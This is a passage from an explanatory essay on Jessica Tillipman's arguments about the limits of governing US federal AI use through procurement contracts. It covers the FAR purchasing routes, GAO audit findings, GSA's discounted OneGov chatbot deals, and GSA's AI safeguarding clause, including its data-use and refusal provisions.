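# Jessica Tillipman on the limits of governing AI through government procurement

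## What Tillipman argues, and how the US government buys AI

Government procurement is how public bodies buy goods and services from private firms. In the United States, federal agencies do most of this buying under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers purchases ranging from office furniture to software and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). Jessica Tillipman, Associate Dean for Government Procurement Law Studies at George Washington University Law School, studies what happens when officials also rely on procurement to decide how the government may use AI.

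Tillipman argues that government contracts need to include AI safeguards but are an inadequate substitute for public law. Vendors' standard terms seldom give an agency the right to inspect or test a system, or to move its data to a competitor later, so the agency usually has to negotiate those rights in the contract. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she calls the wider practice of setting AI rules through agreements between the government and individual vendors "regulation by contract". She describes it as "flexible yet profoundly inadequate" because such agreements bind only their signatories and were not designed to provide the public deliberation that goes into a statute.

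### Tillipman's work

Tillipman has spent most of her career studying corruption. GW Law's running list of her publications, *Tillipman, Jessica*, begins in 2003 with an article on the breakdown of the government's purchase-card programme. Later entries cover the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (the US law against bribing foreign officials) and debarment (the exclusion of misbehaving firms from government business). She and Sope Williams edited a handbook on procurement corruption, published in 2024.

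The first work on the list about AI is Tillipman's *Using AI to Reduce Performance Risk in U.S. Procurement* (2022), an essay for the online publication The Regulatory Review. The essay describes agencies that had begun to use AI in "responsibility determinations", which are reviews of a firm's past performance, legal settlements, terminated contracts and the like. It ran in a series called *Artificial Intelligence and Procurement* (2022). In the opening piece of that series, Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania argued that procurement standards could promote responsible use of AI by government. Much of Tillipman's later writing is about the extent to which procurement can do this.

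Her focus shifted because she found instances of AI exploitation and because US regulation changed, according to a summary of a podcast interview by GW TAI (2026), the university's trustworthy-AI initiative. She worried that commercial terms, limited audit rights and reduced testing and documentation were making an already opaque technology even more opaque. "Buying Blind: Corruption Risk and the Erosion of Oversight in Federal AI Procurement", published in the Public Contract Law Journal in 2026, addresses this concern. Tillipman uses "buying blind" to mean acquiring AI without adequate transparency, audit rights or testing requirements, which the article treats as a problem of procurement integrity. It argues that AI increases familiar corruption risks and adds new ones, and that any safeguard an agency fails to secure at purchase leaves a risk once the AI is in use.

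In *Abdicated Judgment*, from February 2026, Tillipman accepts that AI tools may pose manageable risks when purchasing offices use them to summarise or organise procurement information. She sees tools as harder cases when they take on the evaluative work that procurement law presumes a human will do.

### Five routes to the same system

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI system that reads disability claims and suggests which ones to approve. Before using it on live claims, the agency wants to test it on several thousand old cases with known outcomes. Afterwards it wants audit rights, which would let it examine the vendor's logs, test results and records of changes to the model. Whether it can get the test or the audit rights depends first on how it buys the system. Tillipman's Washington Technology article, *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), describes five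 common ways to buy.

Tillipman says **commercial acquisition** under FAR Part 12 is the most common route for buying AI, though she gives no count. The government buys what the market already sells, largely on the market's usual terms. The starting point is therefore the vendor's standard agreement, including its acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the product. The agency can ask for more, but the vendor has to agree and often wants extra payment. The main appeal of this route is speed. Under the current text of Part 12, which the government posts as *FAR Overhaul*, an agency spending up to $9 million can request quotations and issue a purchase order without a formal evaluation plan or scoring. The benefits agency could get its claims system quickly this way, but it would have only the audit rights the vendor offers every customer, plus any others it negotiated.

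Many agencies get AI, such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini, as **an addition to software they already license** rather than through a separate purchase. The existing enterprise agreement then governs the new feature, and an agency has to reopen the whole deal to change the AI terms. Tillipman observes that commercial defaults therefore usually prevail. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, describes an example in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main civilian purchasing agency, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor also offered a chatbot, though GSA had set no requirement for one. Adding AI this way takes almost no time, but it leaves the benefits agency without a solicitation in which to ask for a trial on old cases.

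The third route is **an order under GSA's Multiple Award Schedule**, a catalogue of approved vendors with established prices. The order starts from the terms GSA negotiated in its master agreement, which the ordering agency has limited authority to change. If GSA secured audit rights, the benefits agency and every other buyer get them too, which is an advantage of central purchasing. Otherwise, the agency can do little to add them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran into this problem when it wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. Its officials told GAO that they could not award a new contract in time to meet key deadlines, so they used an existing one. Under that contract, they could not require the vendor to test the system after award.

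**Negotiated procurement** under FAR Part 15 gives an agency the most freedom to set terms. It can write its own requirements into a request for proposals and bargain over usage rights, data, transparency and governance. The benefits agency could make the trial on old cases a condition of winning and put audit access in the draft contract, although a vendor that dislikes those conditions may not bid. The process can also be slow. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that contracts under the FAR can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval. A model that was current when the agency drafted its requirements would be several generations old by then. Tillipman writes that agencies often avoid using Part 15 to buy AI for this reason.

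**Other transaction (OT) agreements** sit outside the FAR. Congress has authorized certain agencies to use them for research, prototypes and some production, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense signed four with leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. No regulation sets default terms, so the parties negotiate their own. This can give an agency broad rights, but it can also let a vendor embed restrictions. OT agreements can ease vendors' concerns about slow awards, but GAO warns that they risk reducing accountability and transparency, because they do not always include the standard protections of a FAR contract, and officials have to identify and add each one themselves. The benefits agency might not be able to use an OT agreement anyway. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lost its authority to do so in October 2024, when the statute lapsed, and OT agreements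 are meant mainly for research and prototyping, so they are not well suited to buying a finished commercial product.

### How much of the weakness is law

Tillipman argues that the government is buying AI through routes that systematically limit its ability to negotiate protective terms. She also writes that the government can request expanded rights. Both can be true, but they point to different remedies. The law would have to change if it forbids agencies to insist on an audit, but if agencies are allowed to insist and don't ask, the cause is a lack of time, habit or a weak bargaining position.

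The FAR Council, the interagency body that writes the regulation, issued a rewrite of Part 12 on August 14, 2025, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12*. The rewrite is part of an overhaul of the whole FAR that the president ordered. Agencies have been applying the new text through deviations, which are authorised departures from the codified rules. The formal rulemaking is still under way. The Council proposed permanent versions of Parts 8, 12 and 15 on September 18, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*.

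Section 12.107, on software, is the key passage for audit rights. An agency must take commercial software under the licence "customarily provided to the public", so long as that licence is lawful and will "otherwise satisfy the Government's needs". The agency generally must not require a vendor to furnish technical information that the vendor does not customarily give the public. It also generally must not require the vendor to give up rights in the software "except as mutually agreed to by the parties", an exception that applies only to this second limit. The text therefore clearly allows the benefits agency to bargain for wider rights of use, but gives it less support for demanding the vendor's internal test results or training records. Even so, the section limits only what an agency may require, and its wording does not stop a vendor from offering that information to win the business.

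Testing is harder for services than for products. Under section 12.105, an agency should let the seller of a commercial product use its own quality system "to the maximum extent practicable". For commercial services, the agency is to rely on the contractor for all the inspection and testing needed before delivery. GAO found that most of the AI contracts it examined in depth were for services, so the stricter wording will often apply. The text before the overhaul had nearly the same sentence on services, according to a line-by-line comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring, and its rule on products was, if anything, firmer. The overhaul did remove a passage from Part 12 on describing the agency's need, which generally called for larger purchases to include an account of how the agency meant to use the product and what performance it required.

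An agency still has several options under these rules. Section 12.105 concerns testing before the vendor presents its service. An agency may still judge competing products on how well they meet its requirement, so it could try them on old claims during the competition. The duty to buy commercially applies only when the agency itself determines that a commercial product meets its needs. If the benefits agency can honestly say that it needs a system it can audit, a system it cannot audit does not qualify. The agency can also add contract clauses, but this takes more paperwork. Under section 12.205, a contracting officer needs a formal deviation to add clauses beyond the prescribed ones, unless the agency's own supplement to the FAR directs their use. GSA has been drafting a supplement of this kind for AI, in a clause that Tillipman (2026) criticizes as overburdened in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause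 Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, though she grants that it addresses real gaps in transparency and testing authority.

Part 12 sets the vendor's terms as the default and makes most departures from them harder, but it prohibits few outright. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform are more critical of it. In *FAR from the APA*, an essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, they call Part 12 "structurally unfit" for AI that agencies use to write regulations. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to explain its reasoning for a rule, and courts will strike down rules that rest on factors Congress did not intend the agency to consider. An agency that relies on a commercial model cannot easily know which factors shaped the model's output. Goodwin and Salem argue that the agency needs, at a minimum, information about the model's training,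 and that Part 12 is ill-suited to compelling a vendor to disclose it. Their example is SweetREX, a tool that runs mainly on Google's Gemini. The Department of Government Efficiency used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations, and staff who disagreed with its suggestions had to justify themselves in writing. Goodwin and Salem conclude that an agency generally cannot buy such a model under Part 12 and also comply with the Act, and that agencies should return to Part 15.

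The example shows well why disclosure matters, but the remedy is less convincing because Part 12 and Part 15 overlap. For commercial purchases above $9 million, agencies already use Part 12 together with the procedures of Part 15 or those for sealed bids, and Part 12 takes precedence wherever it conflicts with another part. The limits on demanding technical information depend on whether the product is commercial software, so they would still apply to a commercial model bought through a Part 15 negotiation. They would not apply if the agency found that no commercial product met its need, or if the rule changed. Tillipman's own list also obscures the overlap by treating the two parts as separate routes. Goodwin and Salem's account of Part 12 follows hers closely, so it extends her reading to a new setting without independently confirming it.

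### What GAO found in practice

GAO's study is the best federal evidence of what buyers actually do, which legal text cannot show. Between October 2024 and April 2026, its auditors examined 13 AI acquisitions: four each at DHS and the Department of Defense, three at VA and two at GSA. They analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials behind them. GAO chose the cases for variety and states that the results do not generalise. It did not count how many contracts lacked audit rights, so the study cannot confirm that agencies usually buy AI without them. All 44 contracts and agreements also predate the overhaul of Part 12, so they cannot show whether the new text has made matters better or worse.

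In the study, officials at all four agencies and at the Department of Commerce reported trouble with the same six things: finding technical experts, protecting data and intellectual property, slow traditional contracting, defining requirements and terms, testing, and understanding prices. Very few of these problems involve legal prohibitions. In a second FEMA project, which assessed disaster damage from aerial images, officials could not share the model's output with state partners because they had not obtained the data rights when they awarded the contract. Maven, a military programme that finds potential targets in imagery, began without well-defined requirements because the Department of Defense wanted the capability as fast as possible. Its managers then found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology also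 told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist, a gap that no contract clause will fix.

Some buyers did better under the same law. Maven's managers gave several vendors small contracts to try their systems before making larger purchases, and wrote more specific requirements and data terms into later contracts. For USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots, GSA officials reported running reliability tests on the models before awarding multi-year contracts. They also wrote contract terms limiting vendors' access to users' conversations. The benefits agency could do the same, but these are large programmes with more staff and money than most, and Maven's managers needed a first round of bad contracts to learn what to ask for.

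State governments provide a rough comparison, since the FAR does not govern their purchases. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, analysed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and concluded that contracts for these tools "overwhelmingly lack provisions for transparency, fairness, and accountability". States may have commercial-buying rules of their own, but if the same omissions occur where Part 12 does not apply, Part 12 is unlikely to be the only cause.

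Haste and habit therefore deserve a good share of the blame, more than the phrase "structurally unfit" suggests. This doesn't refute Tillipman's argument, because haste is now official policy. The White House has directed agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable and to consolidate common purchases in GSA. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, as Tillipman quotes it, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." A contracting officer who takes time to seek a deviation for an audit clause is working against these policies, whatever section 12.205 permits. Her claim describes the system's incentives well but is less accurate about what the law forbids.

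Agencies' habits should be the easiest part to fix. Officials at every agency GAO selected said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own, and that vetted contract terms from other agencies would help. None of the four agencies in the detailed review required staff to record what they had learned. VA did not record any lessons from a suicide-prevention tool it abandoned in January 2023, although it had several other AI purchases with the same aim. GAO recommended that all four agencies start collecting such lessons, including contract clauses, and all four agreed. GAO's web page for the study lists all of these recommendations as open.

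## Negotiating terms: staff expertise, introductory prices and dependence on vendors

The law gives agencies room to negotiate over AI, but only an official who knows what to ask for can use it. At the benefits agency, that official is the contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the government and is used to negotiating price and delivery dates. Negotiating the terms that determine whether the agency can supervise a claims-reading system, or later stop using it, also requires some knowledge of how the system works and how its vendor makes money.

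### What a contracting officer has to know

Most large AI companies already promise business customers some limit on training models with their prompts and the answers they get. In her essay on GSA's draft AI clause, Tillipman points out that government use also produces data that these promises don't cover. Some of it is telemetry, such as response times and crashes, which a vendor needs to run the service. Other traces, which she calls "data dust", show how the government behaves, such as which suggested decisions an agency's claims examiners accept, which they reject and what they look up twice. From enough of these traces, a vendor could infer what the agency will want next and shape its product and its bid to match. Users' corrections are harder to classify. An examiner who flags an invented citation helps every customer, but a long series of corrections may show how the agency weighs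 medical evidence. The contracting officer has to write terms that an engineer can apply and that let the vendor keep its telemetry without exploiting the rest.

Disability rules also change, and someone will have to adapt the system when they do. The Department of Defense faces the same problem on a larger scale. Trope (2026) explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the department needs intellectual property rights broad enough to modify military AI with or without the original contractor. The department published a guide for its contracting officers in August 2025, partly to help them avoid problems that had delayed earlier purchases.

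Tillipman doubts that the government has enough people who can do this work, and she argues that the Pentagon has made the shortage more dangerous. In their January 2026 AI strategy, Pentagon leaders classed security authorisations, testing and contracting procedures as "blockers" and set up a Barrier Removal Board to waive them. Officials therefore have to argue for safeguards that used to be the default. The strategy also makes "model objectivity" a primary criterion for choosing products, without giving contracting officers a way to assess it. Meanwhile, retirements, buyouts and layoffs are reducing the staff whose judgement the waivers depend on.

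Staff need at least as much expertise to waive a test sensibly as to run it, because they have to estimate what it would have found. A defender of the strategy could reply, perhaps rightly, that scarce staff should not spend time on procedures that add little, but the remaining staff would still need to be able to tell which procedures those are.

The government has begun hiring again, but its best-known programme recruits technologists rather than contracting officers. The Office of Personnel Management's Tech Force set out to place 1,000 early-career technologists in agencies for two years each, according to FAS's *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*. By late 2026 the office's director, Scott Kupor, put the number at 500. These recruits could help contracting officers understand vendors' answers, but their two-year postings are shorter than the 27-month agreement GSA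 reached with OpenAI in September 2026.

Security review is also thinly staffed. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP, the GSA programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, describes itself as operating "with an absolute minimum of support staff". Former employees told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp. A GSA spokesperson disputed this and said the programme had strengthened its oversight.

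The shortage of expertise is real, but the recent departures cannot be its only cause, because the contracts behind GAO's findings on scarce technical experts all date from February 2025 or earlier.

### Chatbots for a dollar

GSA has tried to spare agencies some of this bargaining through OneGov, a programme that negotiates government-wide deals with technology companies. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Similar offers followed for Anthropic's Claude at $1, Google's Gemini at $0.47 and xAI's Grok at $0.42.

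Sources disagree about whether the $1 price for Claude was per agency or per user. The GSA (2025) announcement of the deal gave the price as $1 per agency, and the purchase guide from the reseller, Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, has "Price per organization". Yet GSA's OneGov page listed the same product at "$1 per User", and some press reports repeated that figure. The per-agency price is probably right, since the announcement and the reseller's guide agree. An agency with 1,000 users would pay $1 under one reading and $1,000 under the other, both far below a commercial price. Carahsoft's guide restricted the offer to the Haiku and Sonnet models, which left out Opus, Anthropic's larger model.

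Tillipman compares these prices to a shop's loss leaders. In her 2026 paper on the deals, quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she argues that a nominal price makes a purchase look low-risk while the real costs come later. She connects the deals to **buying-in**, a concept in the FAR. A firm buys in when it offers a price below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss afterwards, either by raising the contract price or by winning follow-on contracts at inflated prices. The regulation directs contracting officers to prevent that recovery, for example by having the firm commit at the start to prices for later years, but it does not ban low offers. Tillipman likewise wants binding prices for the period after a promotion, and public disclosure of those terms as a condition of joining OneGov.

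Whether the OneGov offers were buying-in in this strict sense depends on what the companies expected to do later, which a low price alone cannot prove. Tillipman's argument about dependence does not require proof of intent. Examiners who use a chatbot for a year build up saved projects and habits around it, and the agency may lose the ability to do the work without it. Tillipman told a webinar that she "would weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account. An agency can be locked in to a vendor in this way even if it could move its files to another product in an afternoon.

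Such habits give the current vendor room to charge more. Suppose that moving 1,000 examiners to a rival product would take ten hours of each person's time at $60 an hour, or $600,000 in total. Over a two-year renewal, the current vendor could charge up to $300,000 a year more than its rival before switching paid for itself. The agency can lower that figure by keeping its instructions and templates in a form that works with several products, or by limiting the trial to a few teams. Both are much easier before the trial begins.

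Microsoft set a precedent when it offered the government a free security upgrade after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s. ProPublica found that agencies that installed it were effectively locked in, because changing supplier after the trial would have been cumbersome and costly, and they went on to pay higher subscription fees. A former Microsoft salesperson called the plan "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its only goal was to answer an urgent request from the administration. The comparison may overstate the risk, however, because a chatbot is easier to remove than a security product built into an agency's network.

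GSA makes a reasonable case for the deals. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its Federal Acquisition Service, said that agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. A $1 trial is useful to an agency that does not yet know what to put in a contract, and the experience could make its staff better negotiators. Stanton also argued that agencies that buy separately get different terms and lose the government's combined bargaining power. Several vendors made nearly identical offers, so agencies could compare products at almost no cost.

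GSA's savings figures are weaker evidence. GSA (2026) credits the AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and expanding access for roughly 3.5 million employees. That is about $400 per employee, but the announcement does not explain how GSA calculated the savings. If an agency would never have bought the product at full price, the difference between the full and discounted prices is not a saving.

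Ask Sage, a rival AI supplier, filed a protest against the deals. According to Centre Law Group's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*, the company argued that very low first-year prices, with no clear prices for later years, could reduce meaningful competition afterwards. Low prices from several large companies can give agencies plenty of choice for a year but still drive out smaller firms that cannot afford to match them.

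### What happened when the offers ran out

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers were due to end on September 30, 2026, and the three companies handled that deadline differently. The other two low-price offers are still running. The current prices below come from GSA's *Buy SI* page as of November 25 ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new name for AI).

| Product | Introductory price | Price in late November 2026 |
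|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | 50% off metered use until December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 per agency | 40% off metered use until January 2029 |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 |

Under metered use, the agency pays by the token, a fragment of text that AI companies use to measure a model's input and output. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the company has also waived its standard licence fee of $15 per user per month and requires no minimum purchase.

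In an illustration with invented usage figures, the benefits agency has 1,000 users. At full price, 950 of them ask occasional questions and use $10 worth of tokens a month each, while the other 50 run automated work and use $1,000 worth each. Their combined usage would cost $714,000 a year at full price. OpenAI's discount would cut that to $357,000, compared with $1 the year before. The 50 heavy users would account for 84% of the bill. If the discount lapsed at the end of 2028 and the licence fee returned, the same work would cost $894,000 a year.

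Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites warnings from the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester that metered bills are hard to predict and that a small group, like the heavy users in this example, can run up most of the cost. GSA itself advises agencies to set usage limits. A percentage discount also leaves the buyer exposed to increases in the list price. In its announcement, GSA promises "stable, discounted pricing" from OpenAI but specifies only the percentage, so a contracting officer should check whether the agreement also fixes the list price.

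The renewals count against the most pessimistic version of Tillipman's argument. She wrote, "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal", but GSA obtained discounts of 40% and 50% for more than two years. An agency that dislikes the new ChatGPT price can stop using it without penalty and try Gemini for $0.47. If most agencies still pay for ChatGPT through the winter, they may be locked in, or they may think it is the better product.

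Events have supported Tillipman on disclosure. Agencies learned OpenAI's new terms on September 10, three weeks before the old ones ended. The new deadline for Claude was October 31 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*), and GSA announced the replacement deal on October 27. No agency can plan an orderly move to another product in four days. Google's offer expired on November 15, two days before GSA's website showed an extension (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Google's customers still don't know what they will pay later. According to Carahsoft's guide to the Gemini offer, published before the extensions, agencies must renew at a per-user rate when the promotion ends.

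### One clause for every agency

GSA's other answer to weak bargaining was to write the terms itself. On March 6, 2026, it published a draft clause, "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems," and gave the public two weeks to comment. The draft covered both AI that contractors supply to the government and AI they use to do the work, according to Jenner's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). GSA planned to add the clause to every new and existing Multiple Award Schedule contract, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The clause would override conflicting vendor terms, so an inexperienced contracting officer would start from the government's text instead of the vendor's.

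Tillipman supports much of the March draft, which GSA revised in June. Under the draft, vendors could not use government data to improve their models for other customers or to inform their own sales and strategy. She defends that limit, although she notes that it treats routine questions like sensitive ones and does not define the line between technical data and "usage context". She also thinks the government should test what it buys, but she objects to GSA reserving the right to keep its methods secret. Vendors could tune their products to a fully published test, so she proposes that the government announce its criteria and give vendors a chance to fix failures. She is emphatic that the government should insist on exit rights, and she supports the draft's requirement for open data formats. She opposes its ban on proprietary technology that creates dependence, because the ban would dictate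 how a vendor builds its product.

Tillipman thinks the draft overreaches most clearly where it tries to control the vendor's **safety stack**, the classifiers, refusals and access controls around a model. The draft would bar a system from refusing a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies, but some refusals exist because the model is unreliable on a subject. For example, a vendor might block the claims system from judging whether an X-ray shows a disabling injury, since the answer could be confidently wrong. Removing the block would make it harder to meet the draft's separate requirement for truthful output, and GSA did not specify who would bear the loss if an agency relied on a bad answer. Tillipman accepts that other refusals protect only a company's reputation and could be removed without harm, but the draft did not distinguish between the two kinds.

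Tillipman thinks the government can reasonably own settings and workflows that a vendor builds specially for it. GSA's ownership terms also claimed improvements, feedback and derivative works connected with government data, from the moment of their creation. Much of what a vendor learns from government use can't be separated out and handed over. She thinks limits on use, backed by audits, would address the actual worry more directly.

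The draft also required AI to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and let GSA test for "unsolicited ideological content" using undisclosed methods. Agencies have good reason to want answers that are accurate and not deliberately slanted by the vendor. But the officials judging neutrality would work for an administration that called its order on the subject "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Tillipman regards the result as a political test presented as a quality standard. Venable notes that if a system failed, the government could suspend its use and seek the cost of decommissioning it from the contractor.

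Companies shared some of these concerns, and the revision did not settle them. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that objected to the neutrality principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. They have an obvious commercial interest in lighter terms, but their complaint about neutrality matches Tillipman's, and she wants stronger government rights elsewhere.

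Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticised the draft from the other side. It objected to a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" because vendors' policies sometimes forbid things that the law allows. One example in ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) could apply to the benefits agency: officials use AI to profile disability applicants and pick out those most likely to abandon an appeal. ARI asserts that nothing in current law prohibits this. That claim is too confident, since the scheme would invite challenges on due-process and disability-discrimination grounds. ARI's point about speed is stronger, because an agency could apply a doubtful policy to thousands of claims before a court ruled on it, and a vendor's refusal might be the only thing preventing that. Even so, a vendor can change its policy whenever it likes, so the policy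 is a poor substitute for a law against the practice.

### The small firm in the middle

Suppose the benefits agency buys its claims system from a company of twenty people, which built it on Anthropic's Claude. The small company is the **prime contractor**, which signs with the government and answers for its suppliers' work. Federal contractors are used to **flow-downs**, requirements that they must pass on to subcontractors. The March draft went further and made the prime contractor responsible for any firm that directly or indirectly provides the AI, even if that firm is not a subcontractor. Eyre, Barbee-Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Government*, also warned contractors about this responsibility for commercial vendors.

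Anthropic may have no contract with the government for this system, only the standard commercial agreement under which the small company pays for access to Claude. The small company can ask Anthropic to change what Claude refuses to do or to open its logs, but it is one customer among many and has little to offer in return. It also cannot see inside the model to check whether Anthropic has complied. Yet the small company may have to certify compliance to the government, and if the certification is false, the False Claims Act exposes it to triple damages and whistleblower lawsuits. Tillipman calls this a "David and Goliath problem" and expects whistleblowers to go after the small company because it is the easiest target.

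GSA sought to apply its terms to model developers because a contract that binds only the company supplying the user interface gives the government no way to enforce those terms against the company that controls the model. If every small supplier needed the same promises from a large developer, the developer might decide to offer a standard government version. That is uncertain, because federal work is a small share of the largest companies' revenue. Negotiating directly with developers looks more promising. OpenAI's September agreement incorporates GSA's AI terms for safeguarding government data, although GSA's announcement does not list those terms.

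### Whether a strong default can replace expertise

Tillipman acknowledges a serious argument for the March draft. Lighter rules leave agencies to fill in the details, and most lack the technical and contractual skill to do so, so a strong standard text may be the only protection they get. She replies that the government should build that skill rather than "paper over" its absence with one overloaded clause. GSA allowed agencies and vendors to renegotiate some sections for a particular order, including those on data and ownership, but she expects most agencies to accept the standard text. The sections on neutrality, government testing and American-made AI were not negotiable. Large companies can meet those requirements more easily than small ones, so the clause could leave agencies with fewer suppliers to bargain with.

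Her reply is right about the long term, but hiring and training take years, so it does not help an agency that has to sign a contract next month. She also concedes that most agencies lack the capacity to enforce the limits on use that she prefers to government ownership. This helps GSA's case, since ownership at least requires the vendor to ask permission, whereas a limit on use leaves the government to prove misuse.

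Tillipman's alternative is a shorter standard clause. It would keep testing rights, limits on data use, and requirements for disclosure, portability, incident reports and notice of changes to the model. She therefore disagrees with GSA mainly about what belongs in the default, and she has the better argument. An official with no technical training can ask a vendor for a full export of the agency's records and see whether another product opens it, but has little chance of finding out whether a vendor three contracts away has learned something from a year of examiners' corrections.

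## Checking and enforcing the terms after the contract is signed

After the benefits agency signs the contract for its claims system, its protection depends on **post-award oversight**, which means monitoring, testing, auditing and enforcement while the contract runs. Some terms restrict the vendor, such as a limit on what it may learn from examiners' work, and others restrict the government, such as a ban on using the system for certain purposes. Both kinds are hard to enforce because usually only the restricted party can see whether it is complying.

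### Who classifies a usage log

GSA's June 2026 revision of its AI clause dropped much of the March draft and focused on data that large language models process for the government. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, calls the revision "a dramatic improvement" but objects that its data protections depend on a phrase GSA never defined. The June text treats logs and metadata as government data, which a vendor may use only to perform or support the contract, or as the contracting officer authorises in writing. It exempts technical data about the system, such as token counts and processing times, unless that data contains "government information" or "government usage context", neither of which GSA defined.

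Suppose the claims system normally handles 8,000 requests a day from the benefits agency, and one Monday it handles 40,000. The vendor's log for that day contains times and token counts but no applicants' names. The vendor first decides internally whether the log reveals government usage context. If it decides the log doesn't, many of the clause's main protections no longer apply, and its sales team could study the spike. The agency may ask for existing documentation, but officials who don't know about the log are unlikely to ask about it. The June text also doesn't require the vendor to record that it made a decision, what rule it applied or what records it excluded. According to a summary by PubKGroup, the draft required vendors to report incidents within 72 hours, but a vendor that has classed the log as technical data would probably see no incident to report.

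Tillipman proposes that GSA define the phrase through three questions, which would work as follows for the Monday log:

1. *Does the information exist in this form because the government used the system under this contract?* It does, since the agency's examiners caused the spike.
2. *Does it reveal how the government works, and not only how the system performed?* A total for a server that many customers share might show only how busy the server was. A log that names the agency and the feature its examiners used shows the agency's workload.
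3. *If no single record reveals this, would the records together support a material inference about the government's non-public work?* One busy Monday may mean little. If requests to the appeals feature jump after every change in the disability rules, the vendor can infer that the agency has a backlog and will soon need more capacity, which is useful to know before quoting a renewal price.

On these facts the log should count as government data, even though it consists largely of token counts, which GSA gives as an example of technical data. Tillipman acknowledges that GSA would still have to decide how significant an inference must be, and whether "government" means the ordering agency or the government as a whole. A vendor could dispute the meaning of "material" as easily as it can now dispute "usage context".

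The missing record is a bigger problem than the missing definition, because a vendor could misapply even a perfect definition without anyone finding out. Keeping a record need not take much work. GSA already sorts the system data from its own USAi platform into types, with rules set in advance for each type. A vendor could do the same and write down its reasons once for each type.

Classifying the log correctly also leaves open what the vendor may do with what it learns. Suppose the vendor is hired to find out why examiners abandon a certain form, and discovers that they give up when it runs past three screens. The vendor may shorten the agency's form, but the June text does not settle whether it may then shorten the forms in its commercial product. Tillipman suggests borrowing from the FAR's rules on organisational conflicts of interest, which deal with firms that gain an unfair advantage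 from non-public information. If the same staff handled the agency's data and developed the commercial product, officials could infer misuse without having to prove what an engineer had learned and from whom. The vendor could rebut that inference with dated product plans or evidence that separate teams did the work.

GSA has since issued a version of the clause as a deviation, ahead of formal rulemaking, and incorporated some public comments, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause took effect on October 19, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, and formal rulemaking was still to come in late November. Tillipman's criticisms concern the June draft, so a contracting officer should check each one against the current wording.

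The new clause does help with testing. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that it gives the buyer notice of a model change, access to the replacement, and the right to run its own tests. The benefits agency could use those rights to run its old claims through a new model before relying on it.

### Remedies that come after the harm

The government may terminate a federal contract for its own convenience. The benefits agency can therefore end its contract if it finds out that the vendor used the log to set a renewal price, but the vendor will still know what the log showed.

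A vendor with a complaint about the government is in a weaker position. Suppose the contract forbids officials to use the claims system to pick out applicants who are likely to abandon an appeal, and they do it anyway. Tillipman explains that under a FAR contract, the vendor typically has to keep working and seek relief later through the Contract Disputes Act, usually in money. A ruling may take months or years. The vendor may also struggle to show that it lost anything, since the harm falls on the applicants.

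OT agreements are not subject to that Act. The parties can copy its procedures or design their own, but they don't have to do either, so an OT agreement could give a vendor a quicker remedy than a FAR contract or none at all. A developer whose model reaches the government through a prime contractor has a further difficulty, because the limits on use may be in its commercial agreement with that contractor and any promises from the government may be in a different contract.

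Even with a right to terminate, a vendor may be too late to prevent a forbidden use. It has to learn about the use, give whatever notice the contract requires and perhaps allow the agency time to correct it. By then officials may have screened thousands of applicants. Termination also ends every other use of the system, including those that help examiners decide honest claims faster.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

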